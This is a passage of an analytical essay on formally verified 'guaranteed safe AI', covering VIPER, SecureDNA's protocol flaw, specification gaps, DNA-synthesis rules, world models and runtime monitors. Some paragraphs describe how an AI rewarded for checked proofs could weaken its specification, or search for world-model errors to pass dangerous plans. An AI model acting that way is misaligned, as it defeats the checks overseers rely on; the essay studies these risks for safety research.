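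The claims for the chip went further. Cullyer and Pygott (1987) wrote in *Application of formal methods to the VIPER microprocessor* that the team had used formal mathematical methods to prove that the gate-level designs conform to the top-level specification. The chip was sold as the first commercial microprocessor with a design proved correct.

Cohn, who had done the proofs, was also the most careful about what they meant. Her paper *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* gave the designers much credit for intending from the start to have VIPER verified, but it explained that a proof relates one description of a chip to another. Nobody can apply logic to the physical chip or to what its designers had in mind, so nobody can prove that the descriptions match either. She warned that the word "verified" could give people a false sense of security.

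Customers were less willing to accept the distinction. *Viper and its Formal Verification* (Randell, 1990) cites a July 1990 Computer Weekly report that VIPER's first commercial user, Teknis International Railroad Systems, was threatening legal action for alleged misrepresentation. According to *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's history of the field, Charter Technologies, which had licensed the VIPER technology, sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991. Charter went out of business before the case came to court, so no judge had to decide what counts as a proof.

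VIPER was a small chip with competent designers, and the person who did the proofs explained their limits in print. Even so, the claim had become stronger by the time it reached customers. Companies that sell "guaranteed safe" AI would have a stronger motive to let that happen, and their customers would find the proof even harder to inspect.

### Reliability without proof

By the mid-1990s software ran telephone exchanges, aircraft and banks. Almost none of it had been proved correct, yet the disasters that advocates of proof had feared were rare. Hoare tried to explain why in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996). He found that programmers had succeeded by the same means as other engineers: they followed strict procedures for reviewing designs, targeted their tests well, steadily removed errors from products already in use, and deliberately over-engineered, for example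 by writing code that checks its own data as it runs. Formal methods had played only a small direct part in large programs, though he thought they had taught people how to think about programming. De Millo and colleagues had recommended much the same practices in 1979.

MacKenzie counted about 1,100 accidental deaths worldwide that involved computers up to the end of 1992, and traced only about 3% of them to software errors. Most of the deaths resulted from the interaction between people and machines, which Barwise had thought far harder to model than the computer itself.

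This counts strongly against the claim that unproved systems are bound to fail. It is less reassuring about general AI, because removing errors from products in use only works if people survive the errors and can still correct them. Hoare was also writing before most of the world's software was connected to the internet, where attackers search for the rare input that makes a program fail. The bugs that Claude found in widely used libraries remained after years of the process he described.

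In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem, which Kempe had tried and failed to prove. Researchers also verified a compiler and an operating-system kernel, seL4, that people use for real work. That refutes the 1979 prediction that nobody could verify such a system. The prediction about effort held up much better, since verifying seL4 took about twenty person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and few projects followed it.

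### What is left of the old objections

Both camps in the AI debate have drawn lessons from these events. In a comment under Ammann's defence of guaranteed safe AI, Omohundro calls the 1979 paper a tragic peak of scepticism that "set back computer science by decades", and blames the attitude behind it for today's insecure software. The paper was influential, but Omohundro overstates its effect. Funding evidently continued, since Smith wrote in 1985 that the US Defense Department had spent many millions of dollars on program verification over the previous ten years, and Barwise described it in 1989 as a big business. Maurer's price of $10,000 for two pages more simply explains why most companies stayed away from verification.

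Dickson draws the opposite lesson. He says that engineers have understood the practical limits of formal verification for decades, and finds it puzzling that leading AI safety researchers dismiss them. The history supports him on the limits, but it also shows that many verifiers knew about them and still produced useful systems by being clear about their assumptions. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, takes this view in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025). He says that every assumption behind a verification needs attention, though not necessarily another proof. Engineers can test a chip, for instance, or shield it.

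The best-known objection of 1979, that nobody will read the proofs, is much weaker now that small programs check them. People still have to agree that a checker is sound, but thousands of users can share that work because the same checker works for every proof. De Millo and colleagues were also wrong that no community could develop. People who use proof assistants build large shared libraries of theorems, and read and reuse one another's work much as mathematicians do.

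Lipton (2022), in *discussion about proving again*, still defends the old position, but with a different emphasis. He says that a statement of correctness for a real system is very complex and full of special cases, and that mathematical proof is not suited to such statements. A machine can handle a proof with a million cases, but a person has to decide whether those are the right cases, and making proofs easier to produce does not make that decision any easier.

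On maintenance, Maurer replied in 1979 that if a programmer changes one subroutine, the proofs about the others still hold, as long as the changed one still does what they rely on. Modern verification works this way, and an AI that can repair proofs would reduce the work involved. But this approach only helps if the program is divided into parts with clear boundaries, and large neural networks are not.

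Dalrymple and colleagues guard against the Titanic effect by adding a runtime monitor and a backup system to the proof, but developers under pressure to cut costs may be tempted to drop both once they have a certificate.

AI has made one of the 1979 objections more serious. De Millo and colleagues said that a proof is worth little unless people derived the program and the specification independently. At the time, a programmer might adjust the specification slightly to fit the code. If an AI now writes the program, the specification and the proof, and its developers reward it when the proof checks, its easiest way to succeed may be to weaken the specification until the program satisfies it. Any program would satisfy Ladkin's specification, which is true whatever happens, and the checker would accept the proof. Somebody other than the AI therefore has to judge whether the specification requires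 the right behavior.

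## Writing down what "safe" means

A program can provably meet its specification and still be useless. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-4 wrote a specification for finding the elements that two lists have in common. It required that every element of the result appear in both lists and that no element appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because GPT-4 left out the requirement that every shared element appear in the result.

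The specification gap is the difference between what people wrote down and what they meant. A specification can be too weak and accept results nobody wanted, such as the empty list, or too strict and reject results that would have been fine. Researchers speak of soundness and completeness, but Lahiri and *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of how well AI turns plain requirements into formal ones, use the two words in opposite senses. A safety specification that is too weak allows harm even when the proof is valid, and one that is too strict blocks useful work and gives people a reason to switch the safeguard off.

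Tegmark and Omohundro think some security properties are quite easy to specify, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials. They also recount that the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was eight zeros for 15 years. Even a lock proven to open only for the correct code would have opened for anyone who tried eight zeros.

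### Four rules for a DNA synthesiser

People use DNA synthesis machines in medicine, agriculture and research, but someone could also use one to make a pathogen. Tegmark and Omohundro want these machines to require a proof before they run. Since 2023, participants in the debate have suggested four candidates for what that proof should establish.

| The machine makes | What somebody has to know | What gets through | What useful work it blocks |
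|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing harmful | What every possible sequence could do to people, in anyone's hands | Nothing, if anyone could apply the rule | In practice, everything that nobody can prove harmless |
| Nothing on a list of known dangers | Which sequences are dangerous, and how close a match counts | New dangers, and old ones altered enough not to match | Legitimate research on listed dangers, unless the laboratory has an exemption |
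| Only sequences on an approved list | That each approved sequence is safe | Whatever the approvers misjudged | Every new sequence, until someone approves it |
| Nothing that fails a conservative biological test | A step that the feared harm cannot do without, and how to predict it | Harms that do not depend on that step | Harmless products that fail the test, including some medicines |

Most people would want the first rule, and Dalrymple and colleagues give an example close to it in the 2024 paper. They describe an AI that would reject any sequence that could help produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances harmful to health, and would verify that the risk of harmful use stays below a cautious limit. Dickson objects that precisely predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating the virus and a whole human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced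 simulations of its kind covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds says that the proposal would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Better knowledge of biology would not be enough either, because harm depends on who orders the sequence. A vaccine laboratory and a terrorist might order the same one, and nobody could tell from the sequence alone which of them had ordered it.

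The second rule avoids most of this. Elsewhere in their paper, Dalrymple and colleagues list DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make "certain pathogens" among the tasks that need no complex specification. A synthesiser can check an order against a list without a theory of how bodies work. But the list covers only dangers people have thought of. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that screening has often relied on similarity to known hazards, and that AI-assisted design could produce a known hazardous function in a form that such screening misses. A proof that the synthesiser makes nothing resembling the list would still be valid if it made one of these disguised hazards, because the proof rules out only what resembles the list.

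Omohundro defends the third rule. In reply to Hatfield-Dodds's talk, he wrote that he and Tegmark had never proposed an automatic system for deciding which sequences are safe for humans. They had assumed that someone, such as a biosafety board, would draw up an approved list, and the task was to stop a rogue AI from making anything else. This would not require the thousand years of microbiology, since the machine only compares text. But the 2023 paper gives some support to the critics' reading. It says that an AI for biochemical design would hold back any design that was not "provably safe for humans", which sounds much more like the first rule than the third.

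With an approved list, the proof establishes only that the machine obeys the board, so safety depends on the board's judgement. The rule would hardly affect a factory that makes the same few products every week, but it would do more to restrict a university laboratory, which exists largely to try sequences that nobody has tried before.

Ammann defends the fourth rule against Dickson's objection. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, it is enough to show that it fails at one step that infection requires, although predicting exactly how ill it would make a particular person would indeed need an impossible simulation. The test may err only on the side of caution, so it would also flag some helpful gene therapies and other drugs. Ammann would therefore use it as a first filter. Researchers would prepare treatments in advance against whatever the test flags, machines would block only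 the sequences for which no treatment can be found, and a monitoring network would watch for the rest. Ammann admits that this is beyond current capabilities.

The fourth rule is the most interesting because it could cover unlisted dangers without freezing research. But it covers only one kind of harm. It would miss toxins, which can harm people without infecting them, even though the 2024 paper's own specification includes toxic chemicals. The rule also depends on correctly predicting the chosen step for sequences no one has seen, which moves much of the difficulty from the specification to the world model.

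The two lists are the only rules that engineers could prove a machine obeys today, and their safety depends more than that of the other rules on people's judgement about what to put in them.

### A screening system in use

SecureDNA, a system that a foundation of the same name launched in late 2022, applies the second rule. Laboratories that make DNA use it to check each order against a curated database of known hazards. It is meant to keep the order secret from outsiders. It is also meant to keep the database secret, because a list of hazards could help an attacker. Cryptographers have proved the security of the abstract mathematics behind the system.

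Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, looked at the working system instead. They found no precise statement of what it should guarantee, so they reconstructed its protocols, partly from the source code, and wrote down four goals:

- Only the curator can read the database.
- Only the customer and the laboratory can read an order.
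- The laboratory gets a valid answer about whether the order is in the database.
- If a customer presents an exemption, the laboratory can tell whether it covers the order.

They then ran a program that works out every essentially different way a protocol can unfold when an attacker controls the network. SecureDNA has a custom step that is meant to let a laboratory and a server identify each other, but the program showed that it works in only one direction, so the server cannot identify the laboratory. An attacker who got an honest laboratory to connect to a corrupted server could pose as that laboratory and evade the query limit that protects the database. The program also showed that the system did not tie the database's answers firmly enough to the questions. An attacker could have swapped one answer for another if a laboratory reconnected within the same session, although the current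 software does not allow this.

The repair to the identification step took about five lines of code. Sherman and colleagues proved that the repaired step works in both directions, and SecureDNA adopted it in version 1.1.0.

This case partly supports advocates of formal verification, because the analysis found a real flaw in a deployed design, of a kind that people are bad at spotting. In 1995, Gavin Lowe also used an analysis tool to find a similar flaw in a well-known protocol that had been public for 17 years. But SecureDNA had its flaw despite already having a proof. The proof covered the cryptography, and nobody had specified the exchange of messages around it.

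SecureDNA's designers did not fully accept the four goals either. They told Sherman and colleagues that keeping the database secret is not very important, because public documents already describe most known hazards. They also said that they rely partly on monitoring to catch suspicious behaviour, a strategy that their published description does not mention. Sherman and colleagues still consider secrecy important, and point out that a much simpler design would work if secrecy were not required. No proof can settle this disagreement, because it is about what to protect. The four goals also do not include ensuring that nobody makes a pathogen. The system does not cover someone who owns a synthesiser or orders from a laboratory that does not screen.

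### Definitions that kept changing

Wei Dai, who wrote a widely used cryptography library, thinks the history of his field should worry advocates of provable safety. In a 2024 exchange with Omohundro, he said he was afraid that someone would offer a proof that an AI design was safe, and that the proof, or the definition of "safety" behind it, would turn out to be wrong. He said this happens a lot with "security" in cryptography, even after decades of research into the right definitions. He expected safety to be much harder to define, and did not think there would be decades to correct the mistakes.

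Authenticated encryption is a good test of his claim because its purpose is modest. It lets two people who already share a secret key send messages that nobody else can read or alter unnoticed. *Provable security of Internet protocols* (Stebila, 2018) lists formal definitions of security for this task from 2000, 2002, 2003, 2011, 2012 and 2015, and the last item on its list is a talk from the day before. The definitions grew more complex as researchers tried to capture more realistic conditions.

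A security proof can be logically correct and still miss attacks that its definition of security doesn't cover. This happened with SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to remote machines. In 2002 researchers proved versions of its encryption secure under a definition that treated every message as arriving whole, but real networks deliver messages in pieces. In 2009 Martin Albrecht, Kenneth Paterson and Gaven Watson recovered parts of secret messages by sending a server a few bytes at a time and watching how it reacted. *Provable Security in the Real World* (Degabriele, Paterson and Watson, 2011), a review co-written by two of the three attackers, calls such proofs important but warns of attacks outside the scope of the existing analyses.

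Dai's analogy is strong on the main point, and the more recent SecureDNA case supports it. Proofs are still useful, because even a proof under an inadequate definition rules out every attack the definition covers and lets people concentrate on the others. Cryptographers could also learn from attacks, because the damage from a broken protocol is usually limited to somebody's data and engineers can then replace the protocol. If a superhuman AI found the gap in a definition of safety, people might not have a chance to correct it.

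### Laboratories and persuasion

Hatfield-Dodds has asked advocates to describe a world model and a safety specification for a biology laboratory, and to try to block unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt. Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, is known for work on genetic changes that can spread through wild populations, and he also helped to found SecureDNA. A cautious rule might well forbid his work on these genetic changes, while a rule that permitted it would also let careless people run the same experiments. Hatfield-Dodds argues that safety is a property of the whole system, including the people and institutions around the equipment. The four rules for the synthesiser mostly cover only the sequence.

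Safety is easier to specify for physical devices, but still not trivial. Even a bet about a provably unpickable lock led to an argument over what counts as picking. Specifying that an AI must not manipulate people is much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the related case of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on almost anything about the person who receives it, so the specification would need an extremely detailed world model. A developer could instead forbid advice that the AI believes to be harmful, but would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about the borderline cases.

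A developer might fall back on a proxy, something easier to measure that usually accompanies harm. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that it applies here. For example, a rule might forbid false statements, but Dickson points out that genuine photographs and true statements can badly mislead people when shown out of context. An AI that is good at reaching its goals but is forbidden to lie would have a strong reason to learn to mislead people this way.

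Dai makes the problem harder with a thought experiment about property rights. An AI uses a wrong but irresistible argument to talk the owner of an impregnable fortress into giving up their own goals. Nobody has broken in, so any rule about walls and locks still holds. To capture what went wrong, a specification would have to distinguish persuasion from subversion, and Dai doubts that anyone can do this without first settling what a person's goals are.

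Omohundro agreed that such philosophical questions matter but thought they could wait. He argued that society should first secure simpler things, such as voting systems and markets that provably work as designed, and could then use them to make the later choices. Dai replied that this was more feasible but did not address AI-made bioweapons or persuasion, so it was not an alternative to pausing AI development. Dai's argument is stronger if the aim is to control superhuman AI, because proving that a voting system counts votes correctly does not stop an AI from manipulating the voters.

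### Asking for less

Ammann's main reply is that a safety specification does not have to capture human values. It only has to define which states a system may enter in one particular setting. For example, power grid operators can require that no line ever carries more than its rated load, and they don't need a theory of what people want electricity for. Engineers call this a reach-avoid problem, in which the system must reach its goal without ever entering a forbidden region.

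The black-box simplex architecture requires even less specification. A powerful controller runs the system, with a simpler and more cautious controller as a backup. Before the powerful controller takes a step, a checker must show that the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If it cannot, the backup takes over. Designers only have to specify that the system stays recoverable for the next couple of steps, rather than everything the powerful controller should or should not do.

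Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything that people might want in every context. An approved list of sequences fits level 3, which consists of hand-written rules for limited properties. Ammann is in effect saying that many valuable tasks never need level 7. This is convincing for grids and supply chains, because engineers already work with agreed limits. The argument helps less where there is no safe state to return to. No backup controller can recall a pathogen after its release, or restore the opinions someone held before an AI changed them. Ammann accepts part of this. The plan for AI that can exploit human psychology is to contain it, so that people get useful results without dealing with it directly.

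### Finding the holes in a draft

Advocates also say that outsiders can read and challenge a formal specification, as they can an explicit world model. Ammann contrasts this with training an AI on a written constitution, where it is unclear how the text will translate into behaviour. The SecureDNA case supports the advocates, since the argument over whether the database needs to be secret came into the open only after outsiders wrote the goals down. But people can read a specification and still miss what is wrong with it, as the experts who approved the two-line specification for common elements did.

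People do better with concrete cases, and AI can supply them. Ammann suggests using narrow AI systems to derive surprising consequences from a draft specification. Dalrymple and colleagues would also have AI produce cases in which two candidate specifications give different verdicts. Lahiri's article describes TiCoder, a working version for ordinary programming. If a user asks for the elements that two lists share, the tool writes several programs and looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. It might ask whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If the user says no, the tool discards every program that keeps the duplicate. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% when they used TiCoder.

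Software can also look for weaknesses in a specification without asking anybody. It takes a test with a known right answer, substitutes a wrong one, and checks whether the specification rejects it. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the right answer is 2, 3. If the specification also accepts an empty list, it is too weak. Lahiri reports that this method exposed the flaw in the "strong" specification. Across the whole evaluation, it found three wrongly labelled specifications and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors, all of which human reviewers had missed.

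It is less clear how well AI can write specifications. In a test on hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects, conditions written by language models caught one bug in eight, including some that an established tool had missed. By contrast, a system called 3DGen turned the written standards for 20 network data formats into formal descriptions, from which another tool generated provably correct code. But those standards already spell out the requirements in detail, unlike a request to "make it safe".

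Two studies found that open models often wrote inadequate specifications. In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026), the conditions that one older model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, wrote inside programs scored 0.89 for valid syntax and 0.63 for correctness, but only 0.26 for rejecting programs that the researchers had deliberately altered. The model's typical mistake was to write conditions that were too weak. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 25 open models on 26 system descriptions. With the most successful prompting method, 8.6% of the results passed an automatic check, which did not prove that a specification matched what the user meant.

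These figures understate what the best current models can do, and GPT-4 had already written much better specifications than GPT-3.5. Measuring the progress is also hard. One demanding benchmark requires the model to prove that its specification is equivalent to a reference version. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) explains that when the model fails, it is often unclear whether the specification was wrong or the proof was too hard. A new task has no reference version. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) notes that software can check code and proofs definitively once the specification captures what the user wants, but that the existing ways of judging whether it does are limited. Lahiri's explanation is that only the user can say whether a specification is right.

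When the task is to find the common elements of two lists, the user knows the answer as soon as the question comes up. But an AI could show a biosafety board a suspicious-looking sequence that passes the draft rule, and the board might have no way to find out whether the sequence is dangerous without making it.

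## Matching the world model to the world

The model gap is the difference between a world model and the world. Even if a biosafety board wrote the right rule about dangerous sequences and a synthesiser provably obeyed it, people could die if the model behind the proof wrongly predicted that a sequence was harmless. Three of the five limitations in Dickson's critique concern this gap.

### Symbols, bodies and missing data

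Dickson starts from Smith and Fetzer's point, made in the 1980s, that a proof is about symbols. Physics, chemistry and biology do not come as complete sets of symbolic rules, so to prove something about a drone, someone must first model the drone, the wind and the people below with equations. Dickson uses self-driving cars as the test case because lives are at stake and companies have spent heavily on them. Engineers verify parts of these cars, but nobody sells one with a proof that it will not crash, because the available models of traffic are rough. At best, he expects guarantees about approximations of an AI's behaviour over short periods.

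Traffic is also one of the easier cases, because a car can treat people mostly as moving obstacles. A world model that covered the gravest threats from AI would have to include bodies, minds and societies. Somebody might put a chatbot's answer into a political speech, post it on social media or email it to a stranger, so its developer would not even know whose mind to model.

Even a good model needs data about the current state of what it describes. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping a fragment of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The work took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, and people had to correct the software's errors by hand. At that rate, a map of a whole brain would take up about 1.4 billion terabytes. Dickson complains that the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI deals with this problem only in a footnote. There, Dalrymple and colleagues concede that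 even a perfect theory of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer depends on facts about human cells. They would infer those facts from observations and allow for the remaining uncertainty.

Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates have taken the safety problem and "just moved it around a bit". They now have to show that a world model is accurate instead of showing that an AI is safe. He would rather they did threat modelling directly, by listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or would not happen. He adds that parts of reality are unknown. For example, biologists recently found RNA in the human gut that assembles itself into rectangles, and they have little idea what it does. He is right that the problem has moved, but moving it could still help if a model is easier to check than an AI.

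### What the proof about the Mars lander covered

Dickson cites the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in February 2021, as an example of what formal verification achieves today. He says engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used a tool called PropCheck to guarantee that software bugs would not make the lander fail.

JPL verified less than that. According to Hupcey and Campbell's *Formal Verification Ensures the Perseverance Rover Lands Safely on Mars*, JPL used PropCheck on the design of a programmable chip in the navigation unit. During the descent, this unit compared camera images of the ground with stored ones and steered the craft if they did not line up. Simulations could not reach every state of the chip's design, so PropCheck searched all of them for errors, under every input the designers counted as legal. The search did not show that the stored images matched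 the crater or that the parachute would open. Engineers rigorously tested the vision system on Earth to find out whether it could cope with real terrain, as JPL's *Tricky Terrain* (2021) describes. Campbell works for the company that sells PropCheck, and the title of Hupcey and Campbell's article overstates what was proved, much as VIPER's sellers did.

About half of all Mars probes have failed. Dickson attributes about 20% of these failures to software, citing *A Study on Mars Probe Failures* (Biswal and Annavarapu, 2021), which lists software or programming as the cause of six of 35 losses, or 17%. Using Dickson's figure, perfect software would have lowered the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

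Even that may overstate what proof can do, because some of the six programs failed where they interacted with something outside the program. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter to a mix-up between metric and imperial units. Its Mars Polar Lander probably shut down its engine early because of incorrect signals, according to *A Case Study on the Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander*.

The European lander Schiaparelli, which crashed in October 2016, is the clearest case of a model gap. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* explains that after the parachute opened, the craft rotated unexpectedly fast and exceeded the range of its rotation sensor. The guidance software mishandled the readings, the thrusters turned off, and the lander hit the ground at about 150 metres per second. According to Astronomy Now's *Probe into crash of ESA lander recommends more checks*, the inquiry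 listed "insufficient conservative modeling" of the parachute among the root causes. The simulations had not included worst cases. Spaceflight101's *Weak Simulations, Inadequate Software & Mismanagement caused Schiaparelli Crash Landing* reports that nobody had firmly specified how the guidance system should respond if the sensor went out of range, because nobody expected that to happen. Even a flawless proof that the software met its specification would not have prevented the crash.

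The Mars cases show how little engineers have verified so far, and that gaps in a model can destroy a spacecraft. They do not rule out that someone could have modelled a parachute cautiously enough. JPL had paid particular attention to this kind of motion when it planned its own recent landings.

### Cautious models

Advocates agree that no model matches the world exactly. Ammann replied to Dickson that a guarantee needs only a sound over-approximation, a model that includes all behaviour that can happen and may also include some that never does. Such a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which can be true without being precise.

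Suppose a self-driving car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and its sensors can see an obstacle 60 metres ahead. The car covers some ground before its brakes engage, and more while it slows down:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

| Model | Reaction time | Deceleration | Stopping distance | What it proves at 72 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 35 m | Safety on a road exactly like this one |
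| Bounded | At most 0.6 s | At least 5 m/s² | At most 52 m | Safety on every road within the bounds |
| Too wide | At most 0.6 s | At least 1 m/s² | At most 212 m | Nothing |

The exact model is also the most dangerous, because it would still yield a proof that the car was safe at this speed if fog cut the view to 40 metres. On a wet road where the car took 0.6 seconds to react and braked at only 5 m/s², the car would hit the obstacle at nearly 40 km/h, even though the proof contained no mistake.

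The bounded model covers that wet road and shows that the car must slow down in the fog. It needs no data about the tyres, the temperature of the brakes or the rain, because these affect the stop only through the two numbers in the formula. Slower reactions and weaker brakes can only lengthen the stop, so a proof for the worst pair of values covers every other pair. For cars, at least, this answers much of Dickson's objection about missing data.

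The widest model, which allows for ice, is also sound. But to prove the car safe under it, the designer would have to halve the car's speed to 36 km/h, at which it stops within 56 metres, and keep to that speed even in summer. If the model allowed for no grip at all, the designer could prove only a parked car safe. Researchers call a guarantee vacuous when it is true but rules out nothing of interest. Wider bounds make a proof more likely to hold in the real world, but they also make it less likely that the proof will permit anything useful.

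With more knowledge, the car can recover some of the lost speed. If it had a thermometer, it could drive at 72 km/h on warm roads and 36 km/h on cold ones. The proof would then depend on the thermometer and on the assumption that warm roads are never slippery.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a mathematical condition for soundness. Roughly, when the world takes one step from any real state, the description of the new state in the model's terms must be among those the model allows after one step from the description of the old state. For a car, this condition is easy to write down but much harder to verify, since somebody has to establish that no road in the area of use is more slippery than the bound.

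In a comment under Ammann's defence, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that non-vacuous sound over-approximations are feasible. That is too sweeping for braking distances, but his case is strong where people are involved. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone could build a readable, highly accurate model of human behaviour, since it would amount to a general AI. They suggest that a model could instead allow a set of behaviours for each person, and that the verifier should check the specification against all of them. For a pedestrian, the set might contain every path at up to a certain running speed, and a cautiously driven car can keep clear of them all. For someone reading a chatbot's answer, the set would have to include misunderstanding the answer, acting on it rashly and passing it on to someone dangerous. Since some reader could do harm with almost any answer,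 the verifier would reject nearly all of them.

Ammann also mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was hard to model, but an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann acknowledges that this approximation has no certified error bound. The robot is good evidence that a simple model can be useful, but not that it can be sound. Its mistakes also have minor consequences, since misjudging a ball only loses a point.

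### When something searches for the model's errors

If oil spills affect one stretch of road in 10,000, they add little to the risk of ordinary driving, but an attacker who wants a crash can pour oil at the right junction every time.

An AI can exploit a model's errors even if it has no wish to harm anyone. Suppose one plan in every 100,000 is dangerous but the world model wrongly passes it as safe. A planner that picked plans at random would rarely choose such a plan. A planner that searches a million plans for the one with the best score will come across about ten, and it will choose one of them if leaving out the danger makes that plan score best. The doubt about the model, written ε in the limit on total risk, then depends on whether the model contains any error that the AI can find and use, rather than on chance.

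Dalrymple and colleagues use this argument against testing, warning that an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, but it also applies to world models. Their partial answer is that an AI can be this dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably. That requires a predictable world, so accurate models must be possible. But people would have to model every weakness the AI could exploit, while the AI needs to know about only one. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can read, and people need their model before the AI acts.

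Sound bounds protect against an adversary better than probabilities do. If the brakes can never deliver less than 5 m/s² of deceleration, an adversary cannot find a case where they do. A designer who expects an adversary should therefore base the bounds on what is physically possible instead of what usually happens, even though the car will have to drive more slowly.

### Uncertainty without probabilities

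Sometimes nobody knows enough to give a probability. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, and the 2024 paper requires world models to handle it alongside ordinary probabilities. The usual method is to consider a set of probabilities and prove that the system is safe under the worst of them.

The car's camera and laser scanner each miss at most one pedestrian in 1,000. The bound of one in a million on both missing the same pedestrian assumed that their failures were independent. If nobody knows how the failures are related, a cautious model has to allow every possible relation. The bound then rises to one in 1,000, because the two sensors cannot both miss a pedestrian more often than either one does. This guarantee is a thousand times weaker, but it holds even if fog makes the sensors fail together, as long as each still misses at most one pedestrian in 1,000.

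This method also covers some adversaries. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes models with inputs that an opponent may choose "demonically", so a proof must hold whatever the opponent chooses. Searching for a harmful input doesn't help an attacker who is limited to those inputs. Blinding both sensors with smoke is not one of them, because smoke raises each sensor's own failure rate above one in 1,000. People decide what goes into the set, and they may leave out possibilities they didn't think of.

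### Joining small models together

Nobody could check a model of a whole power grid or factory all at once. Assume-guarantee reasoning divides the work into separate proofs. In a car, for example, the brake maker proves that the car slows at 5 m/s² or more as long as the hydraulic pressure stays above a stated level. The pump maker proves that the pressure stays above that level as long as the battery supplies at least 11 volts. Together, the proofs show that the car will brake at that rate as long as the battery supplies at least 11 volts, and neither company needs to know how the other's product works.

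Stating such assumptions formally, with their units, would probably have saved the Mars Climate Orbiter. But the method covers only the connections somebody has listed. The circuit diagram, for example, does not show the connection between memory cells that rowhammer exploits. An adversary would look for unlisted connections like this, and a system with more parts has more pairs of parts that might have one.

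Dalrymple also wants to use this reasoning across scales, from the parts of a machine up to the whole economy around it. In a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he said people often mistake a world model for a simulator that forecasts what will happen. He wants a model that can be used to check, for example, whether the chance of three hurricanes at once is provably below 1%.

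Such questions can be easier than forecasts. For example, the motion of a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) is chaotic, so nobody can predict where it will be in a minute. But its energy limits how high it can swing, and that limit can be proved in one line. Dalrymple mentions energy arguments of this sort for physical systems. The pendulum argument fails if somebody pushes the pendulum, so the proof has to include a limit on how much energy anyone, including the AI, can add.

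### Whether the science is short enough to audit

Dalrymple's broadest reply to critics is that the relevant science is simple. A good engineering design, such as a graphics chip, can have billions of parts, but the best scientific theories are short and have held up for centuries in situations nobody had tried before. Physicists have tested their theories at energies and sizes far beyond those that affect infrastructure. A superintelligence might therefore produce a proof that no person could follow, but that rests on assumptions the scientific community could only just manage to read. Dalrymple imagines thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists auditing those assumptions with AI's help. The proof would show that if the science is true, the probability of a particular disaster is small.

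In the 2024 paper, Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, where there is no model, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and so needs no model. A black-box simulator trained on data is level 1. The audit would produce level 3, a set of causal models that experts have fully checked. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of the basic laws of physics, which they concede would take immense computation. One system may mix levels, with strict models of its own sensors and looser ones of society.

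Omohundro has defended the same view of physics against Dickson, saying that known theory covers everything in ordinary human experience. One commenter replied that a physicist who knew only quantum field theory, and had never seen water freeze, could not predict how it freezes under pressure. In practice, scientists rely on measurements at each level of description to move to the next. Another commenter thought that unlimited computing power would make it possible to make that prediction from theory alone. Both may be right, but engineers have only limited computing power.

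Dalrymple's argument is persuasive about physical laws but much weaker about the details of particular systems. Nobody doubted the laws that governed Schiaparelli's fall, but its designers modelled its parachute poorly. A power grid has thousands of components, each with its own age, settings and faults, which we can't derive from theory. An adversary has a good chance of finding a relay that somebody wired differently from the plan, even with little hope of finding an error in thermodynamics.

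The argument is even weaker for living things, so Dalrymple has changed his proposal. He used to suggest verifying that a genetic sequence is not a virus, but now suggests verifying that an automated factory makes only protective masks, which requires a model of the factory but not of the human body.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor, which triggers a fallback when observations contradict the world model, could have the car brake lightly occasionally to measure its grip. If it measured less than 5 m/s², the proof would no longer apply and the car would slow to 36 km/h.

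A monitor helps only if it detects the model's error before harm occurs and a safe action is still available. At 72 km/h, the bounded model leaves 8 metres to spare, which the car covers in 0.4 seconds. If the monitor first detects the ice when the car brakes for an obstacle, it is too late, because the car now needs up to 212 metres to stop.

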